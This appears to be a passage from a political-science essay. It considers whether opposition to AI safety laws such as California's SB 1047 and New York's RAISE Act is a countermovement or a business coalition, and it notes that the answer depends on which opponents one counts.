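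The case for calling the opposition a business lobby rests on who its members are and their financial interests. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, so it would have reason to oppose costly rules even if its partners had no philosophical objection to them. Large technology companies wanted the moratorium too, and most of the trade associations that opposed SB 1047 would have lobbied on any expensive bill. A company weighing costs and political risks can also change position much more easily than a movement can, and OpenAI did so on state frontier laws. The opposition also shows little sign of a large public following.

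Opponents of AI safety law can have an economic interest and still be a countermovement, since countermovements usually represent such interests. Some of the AI industry's money also backs safety advocates. The opponents are probably best described as a small movement inside a much larger business coalition. The movement's members want AI to advance faster as a matter of principle, while most of their allies want cheaper or more predictable rules and may leave the coalition once they get them.

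The result of the test depends on how broadly one defines the accelerationist side. If it includes every business opponent of SB 1047, it followed no one, because it was in Sacramento from the bill's first hearing and had lobbied there for years. If it includes only Andreessen Horowitz and the groups it funds, it looks much more like one side following the other. It was not on that hearing's list of opponents, came out against the bill later, attacked the RAISE Act in 2025 and spent heavily against one of the act's sponsors in 2026.

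Whether the turn to Congress came after a defeat also depends on who counts as part of the countermovement. OpenAI had been winning in California, while Thierer had seen Colorado pass a law he opposed. Because the choice of whom to count can make the countermovement predictions look stronger or weaker, it has to be made before the predictions are tested.
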